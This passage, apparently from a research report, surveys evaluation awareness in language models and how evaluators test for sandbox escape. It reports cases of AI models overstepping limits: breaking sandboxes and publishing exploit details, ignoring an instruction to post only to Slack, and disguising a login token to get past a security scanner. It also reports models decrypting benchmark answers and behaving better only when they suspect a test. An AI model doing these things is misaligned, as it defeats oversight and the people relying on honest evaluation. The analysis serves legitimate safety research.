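Researchers can also check, without asking the model, whether it recognizes a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers use. A linear probe checks whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information in a simple form.

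To build the probes, the researchers used pairs of texts that differed in whether they indicated a test. In one pair, a question asks the model if it knows that it is undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is yes in one text and no in the other. If *m*₁ is the average of the activations for the texts that indicate a test and *m*₀ the average for the others, the probe is the direction

*v* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ |*m*₁ − *m*₀|.

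A new text's score is how far its activations lie along *v*, averaged over the text. Researchers can calculate an AUC from these scores as before.

Nguyen and colleagues trained one probe per layer on each of six sets of texts, which gave 480 probes across 80 layers. They kept the best one from each set for further tests, and compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special symbols. The comparisons matter because test prompts often look different from those in real use, and a probe could pick up these surface differences.

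In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied the method to models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They trained the probes on 203 questions and tested them on 400 prompts from another dataset. The signal was generally stronger in larger models, and they concluded that it followed a power law, which would let researchers forecast it in models not yet built.

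The evidence for a power law is rather thin. The paper refers to 15 models but lists only ten from the four families in its main result, and one of those ten, Gemma-3-27B, departs from the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues left out a fifth family, Qwen, whose larger models didn't show a stronger signal. They cited unusual patterns in Qwen's activations and earlier evidence that its models had seen benchmark data in training. Those may be good reasons, but the models that people want to forecast may have seen benchmark data too.

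They also plotted how far each AUC was from 0.5 in either direction. A probe with an AUC of 0.3 therefore counts as much as one with 0.7, although it scores real conversations higher than tests, the opposite of what its training should produce. For each model they reported the score from the best layer, which they picked using the same prompts that produced the score. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck. Recognition probably increases with model size, but these results can't show how fast.

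*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports similar probes on six open-weight models, all with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The internal distinction between tests and real use was present before instruction training and became clearer during the first stage of that training. Models with a clearer distinction also tended to mention tests more often.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that separates one set of texts from another. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about testing. If the test prompts are neater and more formal than the real ones, a probe for formality would also separate them. The surface comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues rule out length and special symbols, but not every such feature. Experiments that change the activations provide better evidence. According to Li and colleagues,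 several groups have shifted safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or removing directions associated with evaluation awareness, so models make some use of these directions.

### What gives a test away

The questions that worked best for Li and colleagues suggest which cues models use to tell a test from real use. Of the six models they examined most closely, five did well when asked who stood to benefit, and four did well when asked whether the exchange had spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone or follow-up questions. People with a real problem often forget to mention something and add it later, whereas someone writing a test usually states the task completely, supplies everything needed and knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

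Propensity evaluations are also hard to make realistic because they need a temptation. The evaluator may leave a password or a damaging secret where the agent will look, and attach high stakes to what it does next. Most office work has lower stakes and more irrelevant files. Invented companies and people may also have names typical of textbook exercises. These cues are plausible, but sorting transcripts doesn't show which details a model reacted to. An evaluator would have to change one detail at a time to find out.

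Benchmarks with a distinctive format, such as the flags in hacking contests, are easier to recognise. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model first searched legitimately, then came to suspect that the question was from a benchmark. It went through the benchmarks it knew of, checking 122 questions from one called GAIA before ruling it out, and sent other agents to look for BrowseComp. The model then found the encrypted answers, which were public, and decrypted them.

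Opus 4.6 only needed to know that such benchmarks exist and to have a web connection, so keeping the questions out of training data would not have prevented this. Encrypting the answers only helps if the agent can't get the key.

In this case, recognising the test made the model look only slightly more capable than it was. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the runs where several agents worked together, though such solutions need not involve recognising the test. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and the published score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

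### Considering, believing and acting

By late 2026, the strongest models very often raised the possibility that they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, is based on its tests of models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one such test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

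The 96% counts every run in which the model considered whether it was being tested, whatever it concluded. The model might have dismissed the possibility, remained unsure, or been convinced it was in a test and behaved no differently. Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows the model to point out that it may be in a test, but asks it to behave as if the consequences could be real.

It would help to know how often Mythos 5.2 considers this in ordinary use. If the rate were 96% there too, the test would not stand out, and the model might behave much the same in both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic for another model, Beam, using an AI judge to count how often Beam mentioned being tested. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The report warns that a model may recognise a test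 without mentioning it.

When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that silence may become harder to interpret. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can do more without writing it down can also recognise a test without writing it down, though neither result shows that models hide their suspicions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had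 expected.

Even a model's firm belief about whether it is being tested doesn't determine what it will do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises several studies that found such beliefs had little effect on behaviour. In one from 2025, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. A 2026 study found that mentioning a test made little difference to what models did. In Anthropic's reruns, too, signs of a real network changed what Mythos 5 said about its target but not how often it attacked.

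Other studies have found a clear effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites scheming tests in which models acted covertly less often when they reasoned about being tested, and more often when researchers suppressed that reasoning. The most recent example is a small experiment that peralice (2026) describes in a LessWrong forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task offered a forbidden shortcut, and in half of the comparison the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

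| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while the newer one became much more careful. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. Telling a model that a task is a test is also different from letting it work that out. Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding benchmark that had no planted shortcut, so it didn't behave well in every test.

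Anthropic tries to measure how often recognising a test affects what a model does. An investigator reviews transcripts of safety tests using tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show whether recognition made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

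### The arithmetic of a mixed result

Suppose a model recognises 90% of the runs in a propensity evaluation. It behaves badly in 0.5% of the runs it recognises and 5% of those it doesn't. In 10,000 runs, the evaluator would expect:

| | Runs | Rate of bad behaviour | Runs with bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| Not recognised | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.95% | 95 |

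The overall rate of bad behaviour in the evaluation is 0.95%, about a fifth of the rate in the runs that the model took for real use. Those runs are a tenth of the total but account for more than half of the bad behaviour.

In general, if a model recognises a share *a* of runs and behaves badly at rate *r* when it does and *u* when it doesn't, the reported rate is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

If *r* and *u* are equal, the result is the same however often the model recognises the test. A recognition rate of 90% or 96% is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but not a measure of how wrong it is. If recognition makes a model more reckless, the evaluation overstates the danger. With *r* at 20% instead of 0.5%, the result would be 18.5%.

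The experiment with the Fable models shows how this could distort a comparison. If the rates with the extra line are taken as those for recognised runs, the rates without it as those for unrecognised runs, and both models recognised 90% of runs, an evaluation would report shortcuts in 53.4% of runs for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5.2. The newer model would seem to cheat less than a fifth as often, although its rate without the line is lower by less than half. It did improve, but much of the apparent gain would come from its reaction to being tested.

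Reading the 5% as the rate in ordinary use requires several assumptions. One is that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it made that mistake half the time, as the judges did with real coding sessions, its rate in ordinary use would be 2.75%, and the evaluation's overall figure would be about a third of that. Another assumption is that recognising the test causes the difference between the two groups. The model might recognise long or contrived tasks as tests more often, and those tasks might offer fewer chances to misbehave.

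The evaluator also has to sort the runs correctly. If the model recognised the test in some runs without mentioning it, counting those runs as unrecognised will usually lower the measured rate for that group below the true 5%. Even with correct sorting, an evaluation with 1,000 runs would have only 100 unrecognised ones, with about five cases of bad behaviour. That is compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%.

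## Attempts to make tests look like real use

Evaluators can rely less on these corrections when models recognise tests less often. Researchers have tried to reduce recognition by making invented scenarios more realistic, replaying real conversations with a new model, and altering a model's internal activity during the test. Others accept that models will recognise tests and try to reduce the effect on the results.

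### Rewriting the scenario

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for propensity evaluations, in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. In a Petri audit, one AI model (the auditor) tests another (the target). A researcher gives the auditor a short "seed instruction", for example to find out whether a coding agent will tamper with a test that its code can't pass. The auditor then writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. Researchers can easily run hundreds of scenarios this way, but almost everything the target sees is invented.

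Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. It added names, places and background, cut statements that the target was not being watched, and made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced verbalised evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The revised instructions alone reduced it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%.

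Anthropic revised the scenarios until models less often said they were being tested, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic expected this silent recognition to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure that doesn't depend on what the target mentions. A judge model reads one audit transcript and one real transcript and picks which one is real. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell audits from real use. If the judge ranks transcripts consistently, the win rate is 1 minus the AUC.

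The auditor received real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to copy from. In 50 audits where a coding agent faced an impossible test, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge also flagged audits as "too clean" less often. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often as before.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested two further techniques. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message. A copy of the target explains what looks artificial about each version, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses whichever of the old and new versions looks more real. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in a knockout. The other technique, DISH, runs the target inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code, so the target's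 instructions and tool descriptions are genuine.

| Target | All scenarios: standard Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: standard Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

These win rates are still low. Even in the best of these cases, the target picked out the audit in about three-quarters of pairs. In the coding scenarios, using both techniques together worked better than using either alone, but GPT-5.5's win rate reached only 9%.

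Critique refinement also uses a lot of resources, roughly as many as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235, and the longer audits found more worrying behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues say longer audits are better for finding as many faults as possible, since current models seem to game tests only rarely. Realism matters more to an evaluator who wants to trust a good result.

Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it tests. After Anthropic made the opportunities to misbehave subtler, some models didn't notice them, so their good behaviour wasn't evidence that they would resist temptation. With critique refinement, the average score for worrying behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score had come from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in blunt scenarios with proof of wrongdoing and nobody to consult, and the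 realistic versions rarely created that situation. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, had refused harmful requests when the original scenarios stated the harm openly, but went along with them when they were part of routine work.

### The cues that remain

Some cues come from the simulated environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results. Others come from the task itself, and an evaluator often can't remove those without removing the temptation. Kissane and colleagues tried a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown. Using real prompts and tools left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real prompts and tools raised it only to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports that the plausibility of the task affected recognition of the test more than the realism of the scenario did.

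*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour in a test can be representative even if the model suspects it is being tested, provided the same tasks occur in real use, because the model will be suspicious there too. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this, since their judge tended to mistake real conversations involving harmful requests for tests. But the argument applies only to tasks that are about as common in real use as in the test, and attempts to shut down a model in the middle of a coding job are presumably rare in real use.

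Removing the environmental cues is difficult too, because evaluators have to know what they are. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had each target model judge its own audits. Before any refinement, the win rate, meaning how often the target judged an audit more realistic than a real conversation, was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. An evaluator who had relied on Haiku would have thought the problem was solved. A later model may notice something that Opus misses, just as malware authors kept finding new traces after analysts had removed the old ones.

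Letting the target model criticise its own test helps because it looks for the cues that it would itself use to recognise a test. However, it could deliberately leave a cue in place for the copy being tested to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this and expect that evaluators could detect it in current models, but they did not test for it.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators who start from real conversations don't have to invent a convincing user. OpenAI described this approach in December 2025, calling it "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed it into a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

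One study cuts off each past ChatGPT conversation after a random user message and has a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader checks its real conversations to show how well the test predicted its misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

To measure recognition, the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue old conversations and take a range of traditional tests, then compared both with its real conversations.

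| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 called the transcript an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasoned about how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

All three rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The separate copy therefore labelled at most about 14% of the replayed conversations as evaluations. In the earlier example, cutting the share of runs recognised as tests from 90% to 14% would raise the reported rate of bad behaviour from 0.95% to about 4.4%.

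The comparison somewhat overstates replay's advantage, because some of the traditional tests, including a mathematics contest and a public coding benchmark, were not disguised as real use. GPT-5.2 often pointed to obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A carefully disguised test would probably have done better.

Replay also produced useful forecasts. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was correct in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming nothing would change from the previous model.

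Replay can detect a misbehaviour but greatly underestimate how often it occurs. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. But for GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which they think engineers can fix.

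Replay can easily miss rare disasters. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Ordinary conversations also seldom offer a serious temptation to misbehave, so replay looks realistic partly because it leaves out the tasks that would make a model suspicious. LURE, which Ahlqvist and colleagues describe, tries to combine real context with a deliberate test by replaying a real agent session and adding a test question at the end. The added question could still reveal that the session is a test.

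### Agents and their files

Recorded sessions are harder to replay with agents than with chatbots, which need little more than the earlier conversation to reply. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files, programs and websites that have changed since the original session. If the new agent runs a command that the old one didn't, there is no recorded result to give it. An evaluator could connect the new agent to the live systems, but the agent might then do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

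Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tool results, with four kinds of help:

- the original session, including failures such as a service outage
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where commands could run
- a searchable collection of tool results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Reproducing tool failures matters because, according to the researchers, agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. They tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had to identify which of two endings to a session was real. It wrongly chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no help and in 49.5% when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

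That result is much better than anything in the Petri studies, but the task was easier because the two endings followed the same real session, whereas a Petri auditor invents almost the whole run. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first message of a real coding session, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20% with either of the team's techniques. OpenAI used only sessions for which it had the complete code. A stronger judge than GPT-5.4 might also have told the endings apart more often.

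The simulator's read-only network access improves realism but weakens isolation. The agent can't contact services outside the sandbox itself, but the simulator can, and the agent writes the requests that the simulator answers. This gives the agent indirect outbound access, which needs the same care as a package proxy.

### Privacy

Replay requires a company to reuse what people wrote to its chatbot. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts, removed identifying information automatically, and published only totals and rates. Leaving out some conversations protects users' privacy but makes the sample less representative, since business customers may use a model differently.

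Removing names and account details doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because the other things people tell chatbots about their lives may be enough to identify them.

Privacy also keeps outside evaluators from using the best data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. This is good enough for a rough outside check on a chatbot, but WildChat lacks the files and tools an agent uses.

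### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Instead of changing the test, researchers can try to stop the model from recognising it. A probe reads a direction *v* in a model's activations. Steering changes the activations *h* along that direction while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

A negative *α* pushes the model away from whatever *v* represents. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 2025 experiments of this kind. Some of the directions came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one about an AI being tested and one about an AI talking with a user. Others were features, which are components of the model's activity that researchers can label by what activates them, such as fake or suspicious content.

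| Test | Mentioned being tested, before | Misbehaved, before | Misbehaved, with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts offering a chance to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 prompts on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios involving financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, suppressing each direction significantly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Most of the directions either had no effect on misbehaviour or raised it to between 1% and 5%. The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective direction, and picking the largest of several results tends to overstate the effect. Even ignoring that selection, 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3.5% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with no steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the same prompts and in over 40% of the research prompts.

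To check whether any large enough disturbance would make a model behave worse, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with equal strength. Mentions of testing fell by less than with the targeted features, and the model never misbehaved. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found that steering open models along a recognition direction had effects that random directions did not reproduce.

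The random features don't show whether the suppressed model behaves as the unaltered one would if it believed the test was real use. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. With recognition suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them, without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic saw this as a hint that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal, but also suggested that the steering might have made the model take every available action without thinking, or damaged its reasoning.

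A direction may also represent more than recognition of a test. Suppressing a model's sense of "fake or suspicious content" might make it worse at noticing fraud, which it would need to do in ordinary use. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's view that if a real situation seems outlandish, it is safer for the model to question it than to play along. The *Beam Model Technical Report* suggests that a model may better resist a jailbreak if it says the user is attempting one. Suppression therefore makes the tested model less cautious than the released one.

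Evaluators can reduce these doubts by checking that the steered model still handles ordinary tasks normally, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends. Strong steering can make a model produce empty or garbled output, and Anthropic excluded such transcripts. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that thoughts about being tested take different forms with different effects on behaviour, so a large drop in such thoughts overall may tell evaluators little.

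I would not expect the 8–9% to match any rate in real use.

The experiments show that the first model's perfect scores depended partly on recognising the tests. Evaluators can also use the results to choose which scenarios to make more realistic, namely those in which suppression changes the behaviour.

### Training models to behave the same

Recognition would matter much less if a model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic's guidance asks Claude to act as if the consequences could be real. A developer could also train for this by giving a model the same task with and without signs of a test and rewarding the same good conduct in both. In the earlier formula, this means bringing *r* and *u* to the same low value.

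It is hard to check whether the training worked. A model that behaves well in both versions may have recognised both as tests, and an evaluator who could rule that out would already have a convincing test. Replay and suppression provide partial checks, because neither depends on the training examples. Ordinary training offers some encouraging evidence. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

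Training on tests can also teach a model to spot them. If training rewards caution in every scenario with an unguarded secret, the model may learn to be careful with secrets, or to be careful only when a scenario looks like those in training, since both habits earn the same reward. In Sonnet 4.5, the feature for fake or suspicious content became more active on Anthropic's test prompts during training, and suppressing it made the model behave worse. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved deceptively on reworded prompts from a published test but not on the original wording.

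Sonnet 4.5 had probably learned both to recognise tests and to behave better. An earlier version mentioned tests less often and misbehaved much more when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of them. The final version misbehaved less under the same suppression, so Anthropic concluded that its behaviour had also improved for reasons unrelated to recognition. Developers can reduce the risk of teaching models to recognise tests by keeping some tests, and anything closely resembling them, out of training.

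### Watching real use

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to look for signs in users' responses to a chatbot that something went wrong, and then to try to diagnose it. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for.

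Monitoring real use detects a behavior only after the model has done it. Users also can't report failures they don't notice, and someone who receives a correct sum has no reason to suspect that the model only pretended to search for it. A developer can limit the harm by releasing a model to a small group first, but a small group will also encounter fewer rare failures. Monitoring therefore works better as a check on earlier forecasts, as in OpenAI's replay method, than as a replacement for testing.

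### Deceiving the model

Most attempts at realism involve misleading the model, and doing this routinely may teach models not to trust evaluators. The simplest deception is to tell the model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model built to produce a marker when it was aware of being evaluated. Stating in the model's instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, and worked better than steering. But such a statement works only while models believe it, and later models may read about the practice in their training data.

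The plain instructions in Anthropic's reruns worked well only because the models took them seriously. A model that has learned to expect false statements from evaluators might ignore a true warning that a system is real.

The evidence for this loss of trust is still indirect, and evaluators have a good reason for some deception. To see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, they need it to believe that. But they can often avoid mentioning that a run is a test without denying it, and developers can tell models openly that some of the situations they meet will be tests. Evaluators could also commit to never lying about what an agent is permitted to do or whether it will lose credit for stopping.

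## Whether a model leaves when it can

Evaluators can test whether a model would leave its sandbox without being told to by deliberately weakening the sandbox, giving the model a routine task that doesn't require leaving, and counting how often it leaves anyway. SandboxEscapeBench instead tells agents to escape, so a model that scores high on it might never escape unless asked.

Real escapes are harder to interpret than planned tests because the model may be partly following instructions and partly acting on its own.

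### What the model was asked, and what it added

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings, a simulated user had told the model to try to escape and to notify a researcher. The sandbox could connect only to a few chosen services, but the model reached the wider internet. It then published details of its method without being asked. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's account, says the details were posted on several hard-to-find public websites.

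The escape itself is therefore evidence of the model's ability. Only the publishing shows anything about its tendencies, and it shows carelessness with dangerous information rather than a wish to escape. The sandbox was separate from the system that stored the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic described the final version as "greatly improved" but wrote that such tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent".

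OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that got past a sandbox restriction without being asked to. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions are to submit results publicly on GitHub, which the sandbox blocked. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, got past the block and submitted its result.

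The model had an instruction to publish, although OpenAI's own instruction should have overridden it. Nobody had told it to break through the sandbox. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries drew on it.

In another case, a user asked the same model to solve a problem, and it tried to take other systems' private solutions from the server behind the evaluation. A security scanner stopped it because it was using a login token. The model disguised the token and carried on, and it told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

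OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. Earlier models had stopped when a sandbox blocked them, so their good record partly reflected a lack of persistence. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and warns that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines for no good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged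 to other employees. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a replay without misbehaviour is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

### How Siren is built

Siren, by O'Rahilly and Kaviani at Anthropic, deliberately and repeatedly puts models in sandboxes they could escape. Each scenario gives the model a routine software job in a weakened sandbox, with bait placed outside. The bait is a file, a credential or an imitation internet service that would help the model finish the job.

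There are 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news article, that all of them run inside a stronger outer sandbox. An agent that escapes a weakened sandbox should therefore still be inside the test, as in SandboxEscapeBench.

The instructions contain no request to leave the sandbox and no permission to use anything outside it, but they add temptations, such as a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure or a demand to search thoroughly. The combinations give more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which are the same for every model.

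Siren separates three kinds of behaviour:

- reaching outside, which includes unsuccessful attempts
- using what is there
- misaligned use, which no reasonable reading of the task would allow

An agent told to search everywhere may try to cross a boundary without realising it is one, so reaching outside the sandbox is not always a sign of bad intent. Taking a credential that plainly belongs to someone else is harder to excuse.

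A test like this also has to make the way out easy to find. Otherwise a weak model might get a good result because it lacked the skill to leave. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain a good result from the newest Claude models, since the older Mythos Preview had already solved every scenario in SandboxEscapeBench.

### The newer Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. As Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported, the model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, puts the number of scenarios at more than 1,800 and describes them as separate from Siren's. Both sets of results point the same way:

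| Model | Used outside material (over 1,800 scenarios) | Misaligned use in Siren (over 1,700 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

All the newer models, including Haiku 5.5, still reached outside in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios (last column). The 3.1% figure is lower because it counts only cases where the model used what it found. A headline that doesn't say what its figure counts could make the same model look either reckless or nearly perfect.

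Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios out of 1,800, which is too few to tell which model is more restrained. The drop from Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. Mythos 5's high rate is also consistent with AISI's tests on the live internet, where it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, and rates the incident as low in severity.

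Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. According to 杨, Anthropic's researchers think training on examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped. This is plausible because Anthropic left such exercises out of Mythos 5's training and later called that a mistake.

### How much the instructions matter

Broad instructions affected the models' behavior more than urgency did. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings changed the rate at which models reached outside by at most six percentage points. Some scenarios also implied that the model could do almost anything on its machine, or asked it to search exhaustively and report everywhere it had looked. Removing those passages lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models. Much of the reaching outside may therefore have come from models taking broad instructions too literally.

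Anthropic tried adding a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules, one of which told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not been given. This made each model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox, and the rate among the newer models fell to about 2% or lower.

A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox cut the rate by 7 to 33 points. Without such a tool, an agent that finds a hole can exploit it, ignore it or give up on the task, none of which gets the hole repaired. Anthropic also tested auto mode, a product feature that checks an agent's actions before they run. The models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios when the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode were combined. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

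OpenAI found an even larger effect after the attack on Hugging Face. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI normally tests research models with short, generic instructions. Attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it instead used a released product's system prompt (the standing instructions) and harness (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools).

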